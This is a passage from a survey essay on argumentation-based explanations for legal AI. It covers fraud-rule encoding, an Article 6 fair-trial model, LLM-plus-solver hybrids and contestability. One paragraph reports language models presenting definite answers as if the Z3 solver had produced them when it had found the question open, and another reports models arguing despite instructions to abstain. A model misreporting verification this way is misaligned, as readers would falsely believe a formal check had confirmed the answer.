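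No form of explanation made either group better at following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. The retired officers who saw the combined explanation reported more trust than the other officers, with an average of 61 compared with 41 on a scale from −100 to 100. With 12 officers spread over four conditions, this difference could easily be chance. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust among the other 180 people, although these participants rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation.

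The scores were low. On average, the officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds and the others in three. The system was right in four rounds, so always following it would have matched the officers' average and beaten the others'. The notes pointed to the correct area in five rounds, so always following them would have beaten both groups.

Some of the participants' comments help explain this. Twelve of those without police experience said they accepted the system's answer when an explanation was hard to follow, because checking it was too much work. Half of the officers wrote that they followed their own reasoning before looking at the recommendation.

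The task may have been too hard for any explanation to help. Nobody can establish which area needs a patrol, so Mehrotra and colleagues decided in advance which answer counted as correct, and participants had little information beyond the notes. The explanations were also not arguments in this field's sense, because they had no counterarguments and a factor's contribution of 30% is not a premise that anyone can dispute. The result is a reason for caution about explanations in general, but it does not show that an argument would have failed to reveal a wrong fact or a bad rule.

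### Nobody has asked defendants

Researchers have not tested agreement, comprehension, trust or error detection with defendants or suspects. They have tested agreement with online workers and students, and comprehension only through ratings from eight physicians. They have tested trust with citizens and police officers, who are the tools' users, not the people accused. The one experiment on wrong advice did not use arguments with counterarguments.

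Defendants might be better or worse than these groups at finding mistakes in an explanation. They have a strong reason to look for them and know facts that no participant knew. A seller can see that the police have the wrong house number without understanding extensions. An error in a rule is harder to spot, and defendants have no special knowledge that would help them find it.

Weaker reading skills probably make these explanations harder for defendants to understand than for study participants. Cerutti and colleagues started with 366 people and removed 199 who failed a short English test. In Mehrotra and colleagues' larger group, 77% had at least a bachelor's degree. A court cannot exclude a defendant who reads poorly. The students who evaluated the treasure arguments also had a graph, worked examples and a group to talk to, while many defendants will read the explanation alone.

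The Dutch mock-up would be a good place to start, since it already exists and ordinary people can use it. Researchers could give some participants wrong advice, caused by a false fact or by a rule like the one about products that don't seem fake. They could then compare how many people find the mistake when shown the winning arguments, the full graph, a single plain sentence or no explanation. To learn how well the accused would understand the explanations, they would also have to let some participants play the seller, who currently has no part in the tool's procedure.

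## Who writes the rules, and can language models help?

In most argumentation systems, people write the rules by translating the law into a form that a program can use. Their mistakes carry over into the program's explanations, so a misread statute can lead to a clear and logically valid argument for the wrong result. Researchers have begun to use language models for some of this work, such as proposing rules or reading the cases that the rules apply to.

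### Why hand-built legal knowledge is slow to make

AI researchers call this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts know much that they have never written down as exact rules, and drawing it out takes time. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) says the bottleneck has kept purely rule-based legal systems from growing. These systems need immense manual effort and break on ambiguous input and situations nobody anticipated.

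Encoding a statute as rules for a program is harder than its rule-like form suggests. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, give the example of the UK Theft Act 1968. Section 1 defines theft, and sections 2 to 6 define the terms in that definition, such as "dishonestly" and "property". Those definitions contain further terms that need interpretation, and once the statute defines no more of them, the developer has to rely on past court decisions. The developer also has to revise the rules whenever a legislature or a court changes the law, whereas developers of medical systems can rely on the human body staying the same.

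### Two groups encode the same article

Scheffers (2026), in *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, asked five researchers in AI and law to turn Article 326, the Dutch fraud provision behind the police tool, into rules. None was an expert in criminal law or fraud. They heard short introductions to the article and to argumentation, and received one or two real complaints from a consumer forum for each of nine kinds of online fraud. Three worked without a language model. The other two could use one, and chose ChatGPT. Both groups had about 75 minutes, which Scheffers deliberately made too short so she could see where people got stuck.

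Their tool took IF-THEN rules and preferences between rules, and built the arguments from these. It allowed only rebutting attacks, not undercutting ones.

The three without a language model split the article into its elements and looked for these in the complaints. They found the attacks hard to follow until they drew the arguments on paper. They also couldn't decide how much evidence was enough. An offer that is too good to be true makes fraud more likely but doesn't prove it, and they wanted to attach numbers to such signs, which the tool did not allow. They also struggled with whether a claim that nobody has supported is false or just unknown. Under one of their rules, there is no fraud if there were no tricks. If nobody has mentioned tricks, this rule applies when unsupported claims count as false, but not when they count as unknown.

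The pair with ChatGPT began by asking it for rules. The article alone was too general for the model to produce rules that fitted the complaints. When the pair gave it the complaints and asked for reasons for and against fraud, the new rules fitted only those complaints. They then went back to the article and built their rules from its elements. They still thought the failed attempt had helped them start, and one agreed that "by doing this incorrectly really quickly, you learn a lot".

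The first group wrote 14 rules. Scheffers counts 13 for the pair, although the published list has only 12. The groups read the three elements of Article 326 differently:

| Element of the article | Group without a language model | Group with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to benefit unlawfully | A separate condition, met if the buyer paid and received nothing | A separate condition, but deception is what makes the benefit unlawful |
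| A false name, cunning tricks or a web of fabrications | A separate condition, with all three treated as "tricks" | Not a separate condition |
| Getting someone to hand over property, provide a service or information, or take on or cancel a debt | A separate condition, covering only property | A separate condition, covering all five |

Suppose someone sells a phone under a false name to keep their identity private, and the buyer pays and receives the phone in perfect condition. Under the pair's rules, the false name makes the seller's benefit unlawful. Because the seller intended to benefit and the buyer handed over money, the conclusion is fraud. The pair wrote no rules that count against a finding of fraud, so nothing attacks this argument and the program accepts it. The first group's rules give the right answer because the phone's arrival supports the conclusion that the seller did not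 intend to benefit unlawfully.

The first group made different mistakes. One of its rules infers fraud from the existence of other fraud cases, which Article 326 doesn't mention. Another treats payment without delivery as a sign of bad intent, with no waiting period. If a shop's website gives two addresses, these rules would class the shop as fraudulent the day after the buyer pays.

Scheffers found that neither group had read the article quite correctly, but the first group captured its three elements better. The study can't show that ChatGPT caused the difference, because the pair abandoned the model's rules before writing their final ones, and with five participants the difference may just reflect who was in each group. Lawyers would probably have misread the article less. Scheffers recommends using language models to comment on rules, for example by pointing out inconsistencies. Used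 that way, a model might have prompted the pair to check what follows from their rules when a seller delivers.

### A hand-built model of the right to a fair trial

Collenette and colleagues built a larger system for Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. They based it on the guides that the European Court of Human Rights publishes for lawyers, not on large numbers of individual cases.

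Their model is an abstract dialectical framework. Like Dung's framework, it is a graph, but each node has its own condition for acceptance, such as "accept this node if all the nodes below it are accepted". The verdict is at the top, above five issues, including whether the trial was fair and public and whether the court presumed the defendant innocent. Each issue depends on more specific factors, and the bottom level consists of 35 yes-or-no questions for a lawyer to answer. The program then works upwards from the answers to the verdict.

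The program matched the Court's decision in 97% of 40 cases. In the main test, on 30 new cases, it correctly decided all 15 cases without a violation and 14 of the 15 with one. Collenette and colleagues compare this with a machine-learning system that was 84% accurate on 80 Article 6 cases.

The comparison gives the hand-built model an advantage. Both kinds of system took their facts from finished judgments, but the machine-learning systems had to work from the text, while Collenette and colleagues read each judgment and entered the answers to their model's questions by hand. One question is whether there was "equality of arms", meaning that both sides had a fair chance to present their case. This is close to what the Court itself has to decide, and its judgment usually contains the answer. The 97% therefore mostly measures whether the program combines the Court's findings as the Court does.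 A lawyer with a pending case would have to answer the same questions before the Court had, and Collenette and colleagues note that the model gives no guidance on how to do so.

The one error, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, came from a single wrong answer, which Collenette and colleagues could trace because the program reports every step. The question was "Did the government cause any unreasonable delays?" In the published table of the model, a "yes" counts towards accepting that the trial took a reasonable time, which is backwards. If the program matches the table, a lawyer who took the question literally would get a wrong result whenever the length of the trial mattered. Collenette and colleagues attribute the error to the way the answer was entered and don't discuss the question's wording.

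The program explains its verdict with one sentence for each node, such as "The case was fair and public", grouped by issue. The explanation is too long for most people. For a second tool, which advises whether the Court would consider an application, Collenette and colleagues shortened the explanation for rejected applications to the decisive answers and the steps that follow from them. If an applicant is neither a person nor a legal entity, the tool explains that they cannot bring a case, that the application is therefore inadmissible, and that they should not submit it.

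Three lawyers, and later another 14, tried the second tool. Most thought the explanations justified the advice and were easy to read. One wanted references to key cases, which would help a reader check whether the rules themselves are right. Nobody surveyed lawyers about the Article 6 program, which had 97% accuracy.

The second tool also shows how rules go out of date. The published version includes a question on whether the applicant applied within six months of the final decision in their own country, but Protocol 15 to the Convention cut this limit to four months from February 2022. A developer can easily change this question without affecting the rest, because each node depends only on the nodes directly below it. Until then, the tool would give an applicant in the fifth month a clear but wrong explanation of why they are still in time.

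Answering the questions by hand is still slow. In *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had people label judgments using a model of this kind, to train machine-learning systems to find the answers in the text.

### A language model reads the cases and a program decides

Language models could do this reading without special training, and a formal system could then handle chains of exceptions, where one exception cancels another. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models fail on such chains. The grounded extension handles them by design, as in the phone case.

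Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, divided the work in this way. They used the method of Čyras and colleagues, in which past cases attack a default outcome. That method normally needs someone to list the features of every past case. Here, a person lists only the features of the new case, and the rest works as follows:

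1. For each past case, a language model reads the description and decides whether the new case's features cover it, meaning that the past case has no feature that the new one lacks.
2. If they do, the model picks out which of those features the past case has.
3. The program builds the attacks between the remaining cases and computes the outcome.

Their examples are credit card applications. Suppose the default is to reject, and the bank has two past cases. One applicant had a limited credit history and was rejected. Another had a limited credit history, a low income and a long, steady job, and was approved. The new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The second case does not count because the new applicant has no steady job. Nothing attacks the default, so the bank rejects the application.

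Now suppose the language model wrongly decides that the second case is covered. In the next step it can choose only from the new applicant's features, so it records the second case as "limited credit history, approved". This case attacks the default. The first case can't defend the default, because a case must have more features than the one it attacks, so the outcome changes to approval. The program has calculated correctly, and its argument is based on a real applicant who was approved despite a limited credit history, but the steady job is missing from the record. Someone would have to read the original application to notice this, but Fungwacharakorn and colleagues present keeping past applications private as an advantage of their design.

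Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested the method on invented credit applications with up to ten features. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o with rejection as the default. An answer counts as correct if it matches what the original method computes from the true features. The researchers assigned most of the past outcomes at random, so the test doesn't measure whether the credit decisions are sensible.

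| Features of the new applicant, out of ten | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a past case is covered | 6% | 13% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Language model alone | .54 | .56 | .46 | .36 | .18 |
| Language model alone, with instructions for the method | .64 | .66 | .52 | .22 | .28 |
| Language model reads, program decides | .24 | .42 | .74 | .84 | .98 |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as cases get more complex. The second row suggests another reason for the improvement, which is that the language model tended to label past cases as covered. This bias does no harm when the new applicant has all ten features, because every past case is then covered. With six features, only about one past case in 16 is covered, and the combined method did worse than random guessing.

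The applicants with few features are more realistic, because hardly anyone has all ten, which include both a consistent payment history and a history of missed payments. A real dispute would also involve only a few of the many features that could matter. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably misread less often, but a single misreading can still reverse the outcome.

### When a language model writes the argument itself

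A language model can also write the whole argument, which removes the formal system but makes it harder to tell whether the argument reflects the case. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) measured how faithful eight models' arguments were to the cases. Each model received a new case and two precedents, all described by factors, and had to write a three-step exchange like those of HYPO, the trade secrets program. An argument counted as faithful if it mentioned only factors that the cases contained. Another language model listed the factors in each argument, and Zhang and colleagues compared that list with the factors in the cases.

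The models seldom invented factors, scoring over 90% on faithfulness, but they often left out relevant ones. When the cases had no factors in common, most models wrote an argument even though they had been instructed to stop. HYPO would have had nothing to cite there. This failure is worse for a defendant than an omission, because an argument with no basis can read just as well as a good one.

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested language models on a later step in the same kind of reasoning. A program generated pairs of cases from the factors of CATO, HYPO's successor, and computed the right answers from formal rules. The models were good at listing the differences between two cases, but much worse at judging which differences mattered given the more general legal concepts behind them.

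In *Cited but Not Consulted* (October 2026), Sadhu, Arora and Seth tested whether a model's verdict depends on the law it cites. They used seven open models, all fairly small by current standards. In one task, they asked the models whether the facts of a case violated one article of the Convention, then asked the same about an unrelated article. For example, they might ask whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters violated the right to private life, then whether the staff violated the ban on torture. Across all the tasks, the models named the right law in 67% to 100% of their answers, but on the tasks about human rights and US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed with the law in only 30% to 77% of cases.

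An unchanged verdict may be correct, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. The result for precedents is also weaker than it looks. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone, the models changed their answer at most 22% of the time, but the right answer had not changed either. The study still supports the warning that a correct citation is poor evidence that the cited law led to the verdict. In the terms used here, the citation may be part of the justification but not of the explanation.

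### Which part can a reader check?

When a language model extracts features from a document and a formal system uses them to decide the outcome, anyone can repeat the formal step, because the same features and rules always give the same outcome. A reader can also follow each attack between arguments. But the list of features doesn't show what the model missed, so the only way to check it is to compare it with the original document.

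*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on translating clauses from real confidentiality agreements into logic. Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then determined whether a given statement about the contract followed from the clause, contradicted it, or was left open. With Z3 deciding, accuracy ranged from 42% to 75%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%. The main source of error was the translations, some of which added assumptions that were not in the contract, such as that obligations continued after it ended.

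When Wang and colleagues had the language models work out the result themselves from the logical version, accuracy rose to between 59% and 83%. But the models often presented a definite answer as though Z3 had produced it, when Z3 had found the question open. This happened in 15% of cases for one model and 53% for another, or 29% for the second model excluding translations that could not run. A reader would wrongly think that a formal system had checked the answer. The only protection against this is to run the solver separately and keep its output.

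The final text can cause a similar problem. In the system that *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes, language models acting as prosecution and defence extract the facts and propose statutes, and a solver checks them against the formal rules. Another language model, acting as judge, then writes the result. Users see the judge's text and not the solver's output, so language models produce both the input to the checkable step and the account of it that users read. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a similar system whose solver identifies the facts that conflict when the two sides disagree. A defence lawyer could use this to decide which statements to compare with the case file.

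Some of the gaps come from the law and not from the models. One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause doesn't establish. Most lawyers would supply that assumption without noticing, and language models supply it too. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples without allowing such assumptions, 71 changed from "follows" to "open". Their two annotators disagreed on 19% of the labels.

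Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change an open result, and that a lawyer then accept or reject them. Similarly, the Dutch fraud tool asks the buyer only questions whose answers could matter. The lawyer would not have to write out all the background knowledge in advance, and each accepted assumption would become a premise that the other side can see and attack.

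## Can an affected person use such an explanation to challenge a decision?

An explanation built from arguments can help a person find something to object to. The objection changes the decision only if the program can process it and someone is responsible for acting on the result. Most of the formal research since 2024 has addressed the first condition, but in criminal justice the second is usually harder to meet.

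### The case for argumentation

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the approach. It assumes that people should be able to challenge automated decisions, a right the GDPR already gives them for some decisions. Few people dispute this, so the case depends on what a challenge requires and whether argumentation can provide it.

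They say a challenge takes four things. The system must explain itself, the person must have grounds for objecting, the two must be able to exchange reasons, and the system must be able to correct whatever the person successfully objects to, which they call redress. Their example is a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment, defined as having a job and no career breaks. An applicant who took parental leave could object to:

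- the refusal itself
- the reasoning in her case, which counts parental leave against her
- the bank's definition, whoever the applicant is

Redress could mean adding an exception for parental leave.

Leofante and colleagues concede that an explanation isn't always necessary, because a bank's applicant can object to a refusal whatever the reason for it. They also set aside objections to the input data as trivial, since the bank can correct an input without changing its model. This makes sense for a designer, but it leaves out the objection that a defendant is best placed to make when their file contains someone else's conviction. One could reply that the defendant still has to learn which data the system used and whether a correction would matter, and an explanation can provide both.

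Their next premise is that the usual explanations of AI systems are too shallow to support a challenge. The applicant would learn from a list of influential features that career breaks counted against her, but not that the bank's definition makes no exception for parental leave.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, agree that the usual explanations are not enough to challenge a decision, and prove it for three popular methods. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This may well be a mistake, but it proves only that the model is wrong for some cases similar to hers, and the decision about her could still be right.

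Their remedy doesn't need an argument graph, though. They identify three kinds of evidence that should make an organisation reverse a decision by its own standards:

- **Conflicting models:** other models, trained in the same way and equally accurate, disagree about this person.
- **Wrong data:** the decision would be different if the data were correct.
- **Overruling evidence:** something the model never considered outweighs its prediction, such as the drafts of an essay that a student supposedly didn't write.

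If 60 of 100 equally good models rate a defendant high risk and 40 don't, at least 40 of them are wrong about the defendant, whichever answer is right. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues also criticise an earlier tool, Algocate, which produces evidence for and against a decision based on norms. Algocate needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of how strong the arguments are, which they consider hard to achieve in practice. This is a serious objection to using argumentation everywhere, but it is weaker where an organisation already works from written rules, as the Dutch police do for fraud reports. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges to an organisation's norms, such as the bank's view of parental leave, though argumentation is most useful for those challenges.

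The last premise is that argumentation can supply all four requirements. Leofante and colleagues cite separate work on explanation, revising a set of rules, and dialogue between agents. They acknowledge that combining these into a complete system will take considerable engineering and that evidence for their claim is still to come. They also accept that other logical methods could help with parts of the problem. Their paper therefore gives stronger support to the claim that argumentation suits contestable AI than to its title's claim that contestable AI needs argumentation.

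### What would have to change?

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, turn part of this programme into a mathematical problem. In their graphs, an argument has a strength between 0 and 1 instead of being accepted or rejected. Its strength starts at a base score, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower. Each support and attack has a weight between 0 and 1. The contestability problem is to find weights that give a chosen argument a desired strength.

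Suppose a tool evaluates the argument that a defendant is high risk, with a base score b of 0.5. The defendant's prior offences support it with strength 0.8 and weight v. A steady job attacks it with strength 0.6 and weight w. In one of the methods that Yin and colleagues use, S is the total support, A is the total attack, and:

strength = b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S ≥ A

strength = b − b(A − S) if A > S

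With one supporter and one attacker, S = 0.8v and A = 0.6w. If v is 0.9 and w is 0.5, then S is 0.72, A is 0.30 and the strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.71. If the tool labels anyone above 0.6 as high risk, the defendant needs S − A to fall to 0.2. There are many ways to do this:

| Change | Weight of priors (v) | Weight of job (w) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Count the job more | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
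| Count the priors less | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Adjust both, as the algorithm does | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The algorithm changes each weight slightly to measure how much this affects the strength. Here, a small increase in v raises the strength by 0.40 times the increase, and a small increase in w lowers it by 0.30 times the increase. The algorithm then adjusts every weight in proportion to its effect and repeats this until the strength is close enough to the target.

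Some target strengths cannot be reached. In the example, no choice of weights can bring the strength below 0.2 or above 0.9. Yin and colleagues prove that every value between the lowest and highest possible strengths can be reached. Their algorithm succeeded on all their randomly generated graphs, but they set each target halfway between those limits, so a solution always existed.

In their main illustration, a user thinks a film's rating of 0.827 is too high and wants 0.3, but no choice of weights can lower it that far. Ignoring the acting altogether lowers the rating only to 0.802, and the lowest possible rating, calculated from the published strengths, is about 0.78. Almost all of the rating comes from the film's base score, which the user can't change.

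A bigger limitation for legal use is that the definition takes the desired outcome as given. A film fan needs no reason for wanting a different rating, but a defendant who wants a score of 0.6 has to show why prior offences should count for less. The calculation doesn't provide that reason, but a defence lawyer can use it to see how large a change an objection has to achieve. For example, reducing the weight of the priors from 0.9 to 0.8 would leave the defendant at 0.67, which is still high risk.

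A challenge also depends on who may change which arguments. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) keep the graph fixed and look for changes only to the initial strengths of arguments listed as open to change. They prove that if none of these arguments has a path to the arguments in dispute, no change can produce the desired outcome. Their search also succeeded more often when the list was longer.

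In the risk example, suppose the defendant may only submit evidence about the job, and the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.5. Even perfect proof of employment, with a strength of 1, leaves the score at 0.61. If the defendant may also correct the criminal record, and this reduces the strength of the priors from 0.8 to 0.5, the score falls to 0.475. By choosing what can be changed, an organisation can therefore invite objections and still ensure that none succeeds.

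### When one correction affects later cases

If a buyer persuades the police that their fraud rules gave the wrong advice, the next buyer may still get the same advice. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls a correction to a single case local. A system is globally contestable if a correction made because of one case can improve its results on others.

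ArgEval recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model turns the clinical guidelines into a general graph of arguments for and against each treatment, with the conditions under which each argument applies. For each patient, a language model extracts details such as age and tumour location. The program then removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met and computes the strength of each treatment option. Doctors can edit the general graph, and their changes apply to every later patient the edited arguments cover.

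The researchers tested this on one older patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval had ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy too highly. The researchers adjusted the strengths of the arguments about radiotherapy and clarified two definitions so that the program would treat surgery as unsuitable. The share of recommendations matching the reference answers rose from 80.1% to 87.8% across 360 invented patients and nine treatments.

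This shows that a correction can spread, but the test was favourable because the researchers knew the right answers and a third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus. The same language model scored 87.8% when asked directly, without a graph, but this produced no shared rules that a doctor could correct.

Improvements are harder to judge in law than in medicine. Dejl and colleagues measure them against reference answers based on rules that an oncologist had reviewed, but no such answers exist for how much a steady job should count at sentencing. A mistaken correction would also apply to everyone, so one successful objector shouldn't be able to rewrite the rules alone. Courts deal with this by letting some rulings bind later cases and allowing appeals against those rulings.

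A global correction would work well for the flaw in Borg and Bex's simplified fraud rules, under which a product that never arrived can count as evidence against fraud. One repair would help every later buyer, but not earlier buyers who had already given up, unless someone reviewed their cases.

### Systems that argue with their users

Two position papers from 2026 propose programs that reason together with the person using them. In Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues' *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, a language model proposes arguments, each linked to the text it came from, and a separate program computes which ones succeed. If a doctor adds that the patient can't safely take the recommended drug, the program recalculates which arguments succeed and may recommend something else.

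*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the program rank several hypotheses and show the evidence for and against each, because people who receive a single recommendation may accept or dismiss it without much thought. In the paper's medical example, antivirals and antibiotics both score 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31. For most defendants in the COMPAS data, case-based arguments could support either prediction, so a display like this would represent the evidence more accurately than a single label.

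Neither paper reports an experiment. Vasileiou and colleagues list open questions, including whether checking the arguments takes longer than working alone, whether people can find the mistakes, and whether their corrections carry through properly.

Both proposals are also meant mainly for the professional who makes the decision. The doctor edits the graph, and the patient may never see it. In a court, the equivalent user would be the judge or a probation officer. A judge who can question a risk score may well help the defendant, but the defendant still depends on the judge to raise the right objection. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) treats contestability more broadly, as something for operators, the people subject to a decision, and third parties.

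### A buyer whose report is "not fraud"

Suppose a buyer paid for a phone two months ago and it hasn't arrived. The seller gave an address that exists. Under Borg and Bex's rules, this isn't fraud because the parcel may still arrive. The buyer could dispute the facts, how a rule was applied, the rule itself or the authority to use it.

| The buyer's objection | What the arguments show | What they leave out | Who can act |
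|---|---|---|---|
| The address is a car park | The program treated the contact details as real | Anything in the buyer's story that the program has no question about | The buyer, by changing the answer |
| The address is real, but a stranger lives there | Real contact details led to "the parcel may still arrive" | What counts as "false" details | A police analyst, once the buyer files the report |
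| After two months, a real address means little | The rule that led to "not fraud" | How often that rule is wrong | The police experts and prosecutors who helped write the rules |
| A program shouldn't be deciding this | Nothing | The legal basis for using the tool | The buyer, by ignoring the advice |

The argument structure is very useful here because the buyer can see why correcting one answer reverses the program's conclusion. The stranger's address is harder because the buyer has to guess what the police mean by "false", but the buyer can at least see from the arguments that the word matters.

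The buyer can also lose the argument and still file a report, which the police will process whatever the tool concluded.

Changing a rule is much harder for a buyer than changing an answer. The Algorithm Register entry on the tool doesn't describe any way for a user to report a bad rule. An analyst who sees the same mistake in many reports could pass it on, but that depends on buyers filing reports against the tool's advice.

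### A defendant with a high risk score

Suppose a commercial tool whose workings are secret rates a 30-year-old defendant with six prior offences as high risk. A second program justifies the rating by citing a 22-year-old with five prior offences who was also rated high risk, on the grounds that the defendant's extra offence makes up for the difference in age.

| The defendant's objection | What the arguments show | What they leave out | Who can act |
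|---|---|---|---|
| Two of those offences aren't mine | The comparison used six priors | The tool's other inputs | The official who can correct the record and run the tool again |
| I'm eight years older than the person you compare me with | The claim that one more prior outweighs eight years | Whether the program could also have argued for low risk | The judge, by giving the score less weight |
| The tool is often wrong about people like me | Nothing | The tool's method and its error rates | The maker, or the authority that bought the tool |
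| The judge may not base my sentence on this | Nothing | How far the judge relied on the score | An appeal court |

Suppose the defendant proves that two of the offences belong to someone else. With four priors at age 30, the defendant is less risky than the 22-year-old on both age and priors, so the second program can no longer cite that case. The defendant has refuted the argument, but the score is still high. It can change only if an official reruns the tool with the corrected record, and the tool may return "high" again for reasons that appear in neither program's explanation.

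Freiesleben and colleagues recommend evidence that would help the defendant more. They would let people query the model with different inputs, so the defendant could find out what the tool returns for four priors. If equally good models disagreed about the defendant, a judge would have a reason to distrust the label, even if the precedents looked good.

Evidence can overrule an accusation more easily than a prediction. A student accused of not writing their essay can produce drafts to prove that they did. A defendant can show that they finished drug treatment last month, which the tool may have no field for, but they can't prove that they won't reoffend. They therefore have to rely more on evidence about the tool, such as its error rates, which no explanation of a single score contains.

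Responsibility is also divided, because the judge can discount the score but can't fix the tool, and the company that can fix it has no duty to answer the defendant. If an argumentation program had produced the score from published rules, the first two objections would be much stronger, because refuting the argument would change the score. The other two would still need evidence from outside the argument graph.

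### What can still block a challenge

An organisation that writes the rules also chooses the terms in which people have to object. The buyer has to express "a stranger lives there" as "the contact details are false", and the bank's applicant has to argue about career breaks. The rules may have no term for something that matters to the person. Ordinary law has the same problem, which is one reason people hire lawyers, but written rules at least let a critic point to the word that causes the trouble. Some of the research that Leofante and colleagues survey recommends involving affected people while the system is being designed, which would help more than inviting objections once the terms are fixed.

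Some objections raise points that the program doesn't cover. The Dutch tool can ask about only 15 facts, and a buyer's best evidence may not be among them. A language model could turn the objection into a new argument, as Vasileiou and colleagues propose, but it might misread it. A simpler solution is to let anyone state that the rules don't cover their point. The program would treat this statement as an attack on its conclusion, and only a human could answer it. Consulting a human expert is already one of the Dutch tool's possible conclusions. Anyone could then force a human review, which would add little work for fraud reports that the police process anyway but could add much more elsewhere.

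When a second program supplies the arguments, refuting them doesn't affect the decision, as the defendant with two wrongly recorded offences found. Defenders of these methods reply that people can still learn from the arguments what they would have to assume for the prediction to be right. An institution could make this reply much stronger by requiring officials to reconsider a decision whenever an argument they used to defend it fails. The argument would still not explain the score, but it would become a justification that the official is accountable for.

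Fraudsters study detection systems and adapt to them, which is a reasonable argument for secrecy. Yin, Miller and colleagues accept that letting people challenge a system also invites misleading evidence. They suggest limiting who may contribute and giving more weight to trusted sources. That could be dangerous in a criminal case, where evidence might count for less because it comes from the defendant. Some features are also easier to manipulate than others. A web shop can easily add a fake quality logo, but people can't reduce their number of past convictions. An organisation could therefore disclose the features that are hard to manipulate and show the others to a judge, much as EU law handles trade secrets in credit scoring.

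The Dutch tool gives the seller accused of fraud no explanation and no way to submit evidence. The reports that the police used to develop it contained the accused person's name and address, but the Algorithm Register entry describes explanations only for the person filing the report. The police could fairly reply that the tool only advises the buyer, that an early warning might help a real fraudster destroy evidence, and that a suspect has full rights of defence later. This reply works if there is a later stage, but the owner of a web shop is harmed as soon as the police take it offline, and should be able to see and answer the reasons by then.

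An affected person may raise an objection that nobody is obliged to answer. Policy texts often call for explainability without settling whether people should get explanations before or after a decision, as *Two Means to an End Goal* notes. The formal models treat redress as a function that revises the system, with no deadlines and no way to overrule anyone. Vasileiou and colleagues recognise this gap and ask who should start the exchange, how to settle disagreements and when to stop. A defender of argumentation could reply that no method of explanation creates a duty to respond, but that this one makes such a duty easier to enforce. An unanswered objection stays in the argument graph as an attack without a reply, so an appeals body could see which objections the organisation had ignored. A law or a court would first have to give that body access to the graph and the power to change the decision.
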